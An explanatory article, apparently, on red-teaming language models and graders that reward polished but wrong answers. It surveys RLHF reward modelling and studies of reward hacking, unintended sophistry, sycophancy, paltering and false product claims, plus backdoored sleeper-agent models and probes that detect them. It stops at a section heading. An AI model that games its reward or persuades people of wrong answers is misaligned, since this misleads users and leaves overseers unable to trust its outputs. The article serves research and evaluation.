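# Red-teaming language models for failures that reward fluency over accuracy

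## What does it mean to reward fluency over accuracy?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn it into a chat assistant partly by scoring many answers and adjusting the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The grader that assigns the scores can be a person, a model built for scoring, or an ordinary chat model instructed to act as judge. Its scores can depend on both the accuracy and the fluency of an answer. An answer is accurate if its claims, reasoning or code are correct by a standard independent of how it reads. Fluency is whatever makes an answer read well or sound sure, whether or not it is true, such as polish, length, structure and a confident tone. A grader that gives credit for fluency when the content is wrong pushes the model toward answers that read well but are incorrect. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs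 or conditions that make a system fail, so that developers can measure the failure and fix it. Here it means looking for questions, answers and graders for which a well-worded wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

A grader with a minute to spare is comparing two answers to the question of which planet is closest to Earth on average over time. The first is the single word "Mercury", which is correct. The second says Venus and explains, under two neat headings, that Venus comes within about 40 million kilometres of Earth while Mercury never gets nearer than about 77 million. Both figures are correct, but they are closest approaches, not average distances. Venus spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, farther away than Mercury ever gets, so its average distance is greater. The grader picks Venus because that answer comes with a reasoned explanation and numbers.

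Real graders make the same kind of mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long text. On a question about open-access publishing, the model chose the wrong one of two options, that redirecting funds would leave publishers with more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations full of economic estimates. The researchers class these statistics as fabricated, but the evaluator's comment began "Agree!" and cited them as a reason.

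### Where graders enter training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to predict the next word in a very large body of web text as well as it can. The text is the target whether or not it is true, and no one grades the model's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, known together as post-training, gives two models' continuations of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pre-trained, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been post-trained, gave the same name in two tidy sentences. In this example, post-training changed the style of the answer but not the fact it gave.

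Post-training usually starts with instruction fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers word by word. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, the standard recipe used about 10,000 examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), graders compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it gives each whole answer to a prompt a single score, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. In practice, the preference stage affects more than style, though Lambert describes it as largely about style. In the open Tülu 3 recipe, a stage with about a million preference pairs made the model chattier and also improved its mathematics and coding.

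Developers can often grade mathematics and code without relying on anyone's opinion. A program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests, so good wording adds almost nothing to the reward. Most questions can't be checked this way, and from late 2024 developers turned to rubrics for them. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model is prompted to grade another model's answers against the rubric, and its score becomes the reward. The grading model is called a language-model judge, or a verifier when it checks listed criteria.

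Whether a rubric rewards fluency over accuracy depends largely on its criteria. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria cover the number of artifacts, the spread of cultures, the sense of intrigue, engaging language and consistent formatting. Accuracy appears once, in a criterion that also asks for clarity and good organisation. No criterion has the judge check that the artifacts exist, so a model could invent all five and still score well. Lambert also reprints stricter instructions for writing science rubrics. They come with a reference answer, treat critical facts as essential and treat style as optional.

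Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and machine graders is that human data has high noise and low bias, while machine feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but a bias pushes the same way each time, so a model can learn it during training.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that a developer who wants correct answers has to deal with. True correctness is what the developer would reward if checking were free. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Human approval is what individual raters give under time pressure. These raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training proxy is a cheap, automatic substitute for human approval, such as a reward model.

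The programming task in the same paper gives figures for all three. A program counted as truly correct if it passed every unit test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem. In a pilot study, human raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, and those tests were simple. The researchers built their proxy to copy that habit, giving full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests. The proxy's scores correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. Because the proxy copies the raters so well, it gives full marks to programs that handle the easy cases and fail on the hard ones.

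Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for reward hacking that also fools people, where the model becomes better at convincing them of wrong answers even though no one trained it to mislead.

Preference is a natural measure for requests that have no answer key, such as Lambert's example of a poem about an optimistic goldfish. The same procedure also collects votes on matters of fact, where people can prefer a wrong answer. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways for an AI system to help people evaluate information. Participants in its user study most liked a pattern named Alternative Framing, which brought no accuracy gain that survived statistical correction. The pattern with the largest accuracy gain ranked only in the middle for preference.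 These participants were judging styles of assistance rather than labelling training data, so the result supports the claim that preference and accuracy can differ, but it does not measure how far RLHF raters go wrong.

The proxy can also have faults that the raters don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, while preference models (another term for reward models) scored a vague list of broad topics higher. Better raters alone would not fix this kind of fault.

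### From preferences to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

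Suppose a grader's score is correctness plus 0.8 times polish, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bare "Mercury" has polish 0 and scores 1.0. The essay on Venus has polish 1.5 and scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. With a difference of 0.2, by the formula, the grader prefers the wrong answer about 55% of the time. The grader does value correctness, since the right answer would win 73% of comparisons if polish were equal. A wrong answer scores higher only when its polish exceeds the right answer's by more than 1.25. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes a language-model judge's score in much the same form, as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

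Fitting a reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the loss to minimise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If 55 raters in every 100 chose Venus, the best fit puts Venus ahead by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The reward model therefore reproduces the raters' weakness, and more votes from similar raters would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

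Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. Their analysis uses mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the reward model can perfectly match the raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the raters' log-odds of choosing it, averaged over the mixed pairs, are above zero. The algebra does not depend on the trait being agreement, so it also applies to pairs in which one answer is polished but wrong and the other is plain but right.

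However, the reward can still favor right answers on average even when a majority of raters prefer the wrong answer in most pairs. If raters choose the wrong answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring, the average log-odds of choosing the wrong answer are about −0.11, so the right answers score higher on average. Raters who firmly reject blatant errors therefore protect the reward to some extent, but not against errors they fail to notice.

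### Picking the best of many

An optimiser picks the higher-scoring answer every time, even when the scores reflect only a 55% preference. Among human raters, the same preference would leave nearly half choosing the right answer. In the simplest case, best-of-N sampling, the chat model writes N answers, the reward model scores them and the user receives the top one. If the chat model writes the polished wrong answer one time in ten and the plain right answer otherwise, the user gets the wrong one whenever it appears at least once among the N, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>N</sup>. The last column of the table adds a few answers that are both polished and right, which score 2.2, higher than all the others.

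| Answers sampled (N) | Chance of a wrong answer: 10% polished wrong, 90% plain right | Chance of a wrong answer: 10% polished wrong, 5% polished right, 85% plain right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 29% |
| 16 | 81% | 37% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 4% |

The reward is equally flawed in both columns, but when some right answers are also polished, the damage peaks and then fades as N, the number of answers selected from, grows. Selection favours the answers with the very highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give the exact rule: the change in how often a trait appears equals N times the covariance, across the model's ordinary answers, between having the trait and the answer's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1. When N is large, that power is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers.

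RLHF training shifts the model itself in a comparable way. In the idealised case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> and rescales, where β sets how strongly training favours reward. With the mix in the first column of results, β = 10 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 10% to 45%, and β = 20 raises it to 86%.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the effect in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made a chat model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment tested agreement, and the scored answers were written to take a given side, so the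 percentages don't carry over to fluency in general, but the mechanism can. Lambert describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful as a typical result of optimising too hard. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the model does improve at earning the reward, but the reward was never quite the right measure.

### The model and the grader as separate targets

A tester who finds a polished wrong answer does not yet know its cause. The model may lack the knowledge, or a grader may have rewarded it for such answers during training.

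To test the model, the tester asks it questions whose answers are already known from an independent source and counts the errors. The tester also checks calibration, the match between how confident an answer sounds or claims to be and how often such answers are right. To test the grader, the tester can write the answers instead of collecting new ones from the model. The most useful are matched pairs, in which two answers differ in wording but not in correctness, or in correctness but not in wording. If the score changes when only the wording does, the grader is rewarding fluency. Another measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts as correct, which applies to people as well as to reward models and language-model judges.

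A bad result for the grader does not establish that the model will fail, or the reverse. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift under training depends on how mixed the model's answers were before training, as well as on the gap in reward. A model that writes the polished wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts would return it only about 0.16% of the time under best-of-16, even with the flawed grader from the example. The same grader could do serious harm to a less knowledgeable model, so a test on a strong model can make a poor grader look safe.

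### How this differs from red-teaming for harmful content

Red-teaming is better known as a way to find harmful content, such as abuse and dangerous instructions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Testers can usually recognise these harmful outputs by reading them, and often a program can too. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used an existing toxicity classifier to train a generator of hostile prompts, which raised the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2-xl, a small early model, from under 1% to an average of 31%. They also point out that if a classifier can already identify a failure, developers can filter it out, which limits what red-teaming adds.

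They had more trouble with false statements. They first had to define "false", and settled for statements that a typical person would know to be false. Contractors then labelled 20,000 sentences from a version of GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Each sentence had two annotators, who agreed on 60.5% of them. In 11.7% of cases, one marked the sentence true and the other false. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. The prompt generator exploited this classifier by finding toxic and nonsensical text that the classifier reliably marked as false, so the search produced almost nothing useful about the model's factual errors.

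Common knowledge also catches only the easier errors. It would miss the one in the essay on Venus, where each figure is true but the conclusion is wrong, and a second hurried reader would probably agree with the first. Before the graders see the answers, the tester needs to choose a standard from outside the text, such as an answer key, a full set of unit tests, a proof checker or an expert with enough time.

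## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known correct answers. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers even though hardly any more were correct, and they accepted far more of the wrong ones. Other researchers later found that the training setup for one of the tasks had left out most of the text that the questions were about. This doesn't change how people judged the answers, but it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

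### The experiment

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers. The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark, and the full set of tests determined whether each solution was correct.

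The reading model was Llama-2-7B and the programming model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, both with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers first trained each one to imitate worked examples, which produced the initial model for the comparison. They then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that keeps training stable by adjusting the model in small steps.

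They tried two rewards for the reading task. The task-specific reward model was trained to predict human judgments of arguments about similar passages. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter prompts and vote between two models' answers. No comparable set of human judgments existed for programs, so the researchers used the reward described earlier, based on the two simplest tests. A test counted as simple if many of the initial model's programs passed it.

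The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who agreed blindly, worked carelessly or cheated. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Reading evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programming evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

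### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. Out of every 100 wrong programs, evaluators approved about 30 before RLHF and 48 after. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward for reading, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time.

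The false positive rates cover only questions that both the initial and the trained model got wrong. Otherwise the rates could rise even if no answer became more persuasive. Suppose a model gets 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones wrong, and evaluators accept 20% of the wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of those to the hard ones. The overall rate is 44%. If training fixes all the easy errors and leaves the other wrong answers unchanged, the rate rises to 60%.

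In the reading task, comparing only questions that both models got wrong produces nearly matched pairs. Each question has two options, so both models must have picked the same wrong one, and any difference in approval comes from their arguments, which can differ in the evidence they cite as well as in wording. Two wrong programs are less alike, because one can fail many more tests than the other. The sampling also leaves only about 100 cases per comparison in which both models were wrong, so the percentages are not precise to the decimal places reported.

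The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged people from choosing "unsure", so these figures are not true probabilities.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators on the reading task with the task-specific reward, 76% on the reading task with the general reward, and 90% on the programming task. The average rise was statistically significant in all three cases, but only narrowly for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. People also didn't put in less effort with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and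 programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests for it.

As a control, the researchers also trained models to be correct, using the answer key or the full set of tests as the reward, and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Since the training procedure was the same, this suggests that the reward, rather than PPO, caused the persuasive errors.

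### How the wrong answers got past people

The initial reading model invented evidence, but it was often nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as the economic estimates in the open-access example. The real passages it selected were also more persuasive. In a story about rulers called the Belphins, both models generated arguments for the wrong answer, that the rulers were an alien race and not robots. An evaluator objected that the initial model's quotation did not support this, but accepted the evidence the trained model selected. Checking that a quotation is accurate does not catch this error, because the quoted words are in the source.

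Training also removed signs that an answer was wrong. The initial model sometimes started out defending one option and then switched to the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong option, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to spot.

Programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The initial model's program checked the previous two customers' banknotes without first making sure there were two previous customers, and evaluators easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

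Wrong programs from the trained model also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, and training had rewarded programs for passing that kind of test. In one case, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, while the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The evaluator easily found the error in the first program because it was neatly split into functions, but the second passed every test the evaluator wrote. The less readable program was more convincing in this case, so a tester who checks only for polished presentation would miss this failure.

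Developers often check a model by reading a few of its answers. Wen and colleagues warn that this may fail here, since the answers can mislead developers in the same way they mislead evaluators.

### What the reward model could not check

The most serious objection concerns the training set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that major bugs may account for much of the result. In the reading task, both reward models received the question, the options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, about 480 tokens. The critics used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether these openings were enough to answer the questions, and it rated 88.6% of those in the training set insufficient. When the model can't find the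 answer and the reward model can't check it, training can improve little except the argument.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Next they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an option. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

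The original authors replied that they intended the reward to be flawed. They argue that human raters with little time can't check long articles either, and that many developers outside the largest companies shorten texts to save computing power. An appendix to the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the critics found no mention of the shortened passages in the paper.

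The critics did not repeat the human study, so their work does not overturn the finding that people accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. It does narrow the conditions under which we should expect training to produce such answers. The control run fits this reading, because its reward came from the answer key and the model did learn to be correct. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model usually sees any document the user supplies. When a question depends on facts outside the prompt, the reward model can check them only against what it learned in training. The reading experiment is more informative about that case than about questions on a supplied text.

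This criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward gave credit only for passing two easy tests. Running many varied tests during training would remove most of the opportunity that this model exploited.

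Both models were small and dated from around 2023. More capable models might make fewer errors, or errors that are harder to find. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill. Their time limits were short but not unrealistic since, as they note, anonymous users who vote on public sites may spend only a minute on a judgement. Longer limits could reduce the false positive rate, especially where evaluators have a passage or a working program to check.

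Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports results for DPO on Mistral-7B, another small model, tested on 22,267 questions. The model gave confident false answers to 7.72% of them after training on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversational preferences, and to 7.32% after training on UltraFeedback, a different preference dataset. The paper treats the difference as evidence that conversational preferences do more damage, but the difference is 88 answers, and the test did not measure whether readers believed the errors.

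### Planted deception and a probe that missed

Wen and colleagues call sophistry intended if researchers deliberately use the prompt, the training data or the reward to steer a model toward misleading behaviour. Earlier experiments did this by instructing a model to deceive people, training one to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared, or building a reward around known forms of flattery. Sophistry is unintended if the prompt, data and reward were all chosen without that aim. The critics dispute whether this experiment qualifies as unintended, because withholding the passage gave the model little alternative to persuasion. Wen and colleagues accept that intention is a matter of degree but still call the sophistry unintended.

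Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents", models fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found a simple way to detect them. They gave the model two short exchanges in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI, one answered "yes" and the other "no". For each, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction. The method, called a probe, scores a new output by how far its activations lie along that direction.

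Wen and colleagues report that this probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agents. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance. The team strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the activations and trying many settings, but even the best version did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model.

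A likely explanation is that a sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, and the trigger causes an internal change that the probe can detect. A model trained for approval has no trigger, and it may produce right and wrong answers in the same way, with no internal sign of which are wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the failure of one kind of probe on one small model does not rule out better detectors.

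Even so, the result is a warning about tests that tell a model to mislead and then check whether a detector notices. A detector could pass by recognising that the model is following an instruction to deceive, but there is no such instruction when a model simply makes a persuasive error. To test for that, researchers need wrong answers that arise from ordinary training, identified by an outside standard. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, committed in advance to using the finding as the explanation if one of its own experiments found no effect. Because the original comparison was so narrow, a null result in that experiment would have other plausible explanations too.

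### When claims stop following beliefs

A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken, or it may be asserting something that it would itself rate as unlikely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth. In their main test, a simulated shop, an assistant has information about the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for one feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this open.

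| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8B, and Llama-2-7B changed similarly. In one exchange about televisions, the assistant told the customer before RLHF that two of the televisions did not specify a panel type, but after RLHF it suggested that those two might offer deeper blacks and a wider viewing angle.

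To compare claims with beliefs, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1-|r|, \qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ<sub>1</sub> is the model's average belief in statements it claims are true, μ<sub>0</sub> is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose a model gives 50 statements a 90% chance of being true and another 50 a 10% chance. If it claims that only the likely ones are true, the index is 0. If it also claims that 40 of the unlikely ones are true, the index rises to 0.67.

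RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. The result fits that conclusion, but the index would also approach 1 for a model that said yes to nearly everything, and the table shows a strong shift toward answering yes. A multiple-choice answer is also only an indirect measure of what a model believes.

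The approval in this training came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people, as the same group explain in an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations before learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Satisfaction ratings rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before judging, training increased that value instead. As in the control run on reading and programming, giving the grader better information changed what the model learned.

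Liang and colleagues also estimated which kinds of misleading language did the most harm. They scored purchases from −1, for a product that lacked the feature, to 1, for the cheapest suitable one. Before RLHF, paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, was associated with a purchase score 0.49 lower. After RLHF, the difference was 0.89. Empty rhetoric, the category closest to polish alone, had no significant effect at either stage. The calculation did not adjust for whether the product had the feature, so some of the difference may arise because assistants paltered most when the product lacked it.

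In the shop, the share of answers with paltering rose by 57.8% and the share with unverified claims rose by 55.6%, but in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, both rose by less than 10%. Another language model assigned these labels, and people asked to do the same agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The figures for false claims about products are more reliable because the researchers could check each claim against a list of features.

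## How does wording change what readers believe?

Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after RLHF, but training can change an answer's evidence along with its wording. Other researchers controlled the wording themselves and found that raters miss more factual errors in assertive answers, and that a politely phrased correction often leaves a false belief in place. People resist a wrong answer best when they are already sure of the right one, but people who ask a chatbot are often unsure.

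### Assertive answers and long explanations

In an early experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Paid online workers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

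| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers probably did contain fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The two sets were therefore not matched pairs, and the comparison depends on the researchers' own count, which is rough. The sample had about 60 answers in each of five styles, so 24.6% is only about 15 answers, and the people who checked them had proposed the hypothesis. The other two styles, simple and complex language, made little difference to how many factual errors the workers reported.

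Asking raters about facts separately from overall quality does not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although an off-topic claim can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression and then judge the details by it. If so, a good impression could also lead raters to miss errors.

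The length of an answer can affect how confident readers are in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 95%, but explains both in the same assured tone. A reader who is 85% confident in each is 25 points too confident in the weaker answer and can't tell which answer is weaker.

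In one set of experiments, people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. This suggests that readers respond to expressions of doubt when the model includes them.

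### How to measure a change in belief

To find out whether an answer changed readers' minds, researchers ask them to rate a statement's accuracy before and after reading the answer. Error counts and confidence ratings only show what people think of the answer. Without the first accuracy rating, a group that ends with an average of 2.5 out of 5 for a false statement could seem well corrected even if it started at 2.4 and the answer did no good.

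Researchers randomly assign readers to different wordings of a statement. If readers chose their own version, those who already believed the statement might prefer the confident one, and the wording would appear to have caused their belief. With enough people, random assignment evens out such differences between the groups.

Researchers also conceal a study's purpose, because people who know it is testing misinformation will look for misinformation. Hosking and colleagues saw a mild form of this in workers who had just checked an answer for a list of errors. The overall scores these workers gave followed those errors more closely than the scores from people who had not seen the list. Researchers commonly give participants a cover task and explain the real purpose at the end.

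Some people change their rating just because they are asked again, especially if they were guessing. To measure this effect, researchers can have a control group rate the statement twice without reading an answer in between. If belief in a false statement falls by 0.4 points after a cautious correction and by 0.3 points in the control group, the correction accounts for only 0.1 points of the drop. Without a control group, researchers can still compare wordings, but they can't tell whether the least effective one helped slightly, did nothing or made matters worse.

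### Corrections that readers miss

Tests for sycophancy usually label each reply only by whether the model corrected the user's mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looked at how models word their corrections and whether readers take them in. The researchers completed questions from a multilingual exam benchmark with wrong answer options, producing 537 false statements in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba). They gave these statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open models.

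One prompt asked directly whether the statement was true. In the others, the user was looking for information and mentioned the false statement along the way, either as a student who wanted search terms for an exam or as a professor who wanted academic papers. The researchers then labelled individual phrases in the replies:

- Explicit refutation says that the statement is wrong.
- Indirect pushback hedges or offers an alternative, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification.
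- Praise compliments the statement, for example as insightful.
- Confirmation treats it as correct, or at least partly correct.

Gemini 3.5 Flash applied the labels. Its agreement with native speakers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 depending on the language. Pairs of native speakers agreed with each other at 0.80 to 0.89, but in languages other than English they started from one person's suggested labels, which probably raised their agreement. The model generally had the most trouble recognising indirect pushback.

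Models pushed back in 65.3% of replies to the student and professor prompts. They mixed pushback with affirmation in 29.4% of all these replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its replies. The affirmation usually came first. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back explicitly refuted the statement, and in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba most pushed back only indirectly. Most models corrected the user less often than they did when asked directly about the same statements, so lack of knowledge does not explain all the missing corrections. They also pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

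The researchers then recruited 100 people each for English, German and Chinese through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding replies in those languages. Each participant read five replies of one randomly assigned kind: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers said they were studying how well AI responds to requests for information and asked participants to pick the three best search terms from each reply. Participants rated the statement's accuracy from 1 to 5 before and after reading, and learned at the end that all the statements were false.

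Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs toward the truth. Even after reading one, participants marked the false statement as inaccurate in fewer than half of ratings (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German), compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect pushback alone. Replies to these prompts averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. The researchers had chosen replies with the correction in the first fifth of the text, so readers may do worse when it comes later.

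The study had no group that rated the statements twice without reading a reply. The baseline was affirmation alone, so the results show which wording worked better but not how much each one helped. The replies were also real model outputs rather than edited versions of one text, so an explicit refutation, for example, may have come with a clearer explanation, which could account for part of its advantage. Each wording had only about 25 readers per language and five false statements, so a single unusual reply could noticeably affect the result.

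Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly reduced belief in the false statements. Readers who are used to indirect criticism might recognise it more easily, but that would not explain why explicit refutation failed. The Chinese speakers were also more educated on average, and they read different replies, partly about different subjects. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it gives little evidence that blunt corrections work best in every language.

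The researchers also tried to get more corrections by beginning each reply with "Wait a minute", or a translation of it, and letting the model continue from there. Pushback increased on samples of 500 prompts per model and language. For some models in English, it matched the rate when they were asked directly whether the statement was true. The replies also contained less affirmation and indirectness, though some remained.

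Some of these gains came with more false positives, meaning objections to true statements. A tester who uses only false statements would miss this, because a model that objects to everything would get a perfect score. The researchers measured the effect on the models' replies but did not repeat the reader study, so it isn't known whether the extra corrections changed anyone's mind.

### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

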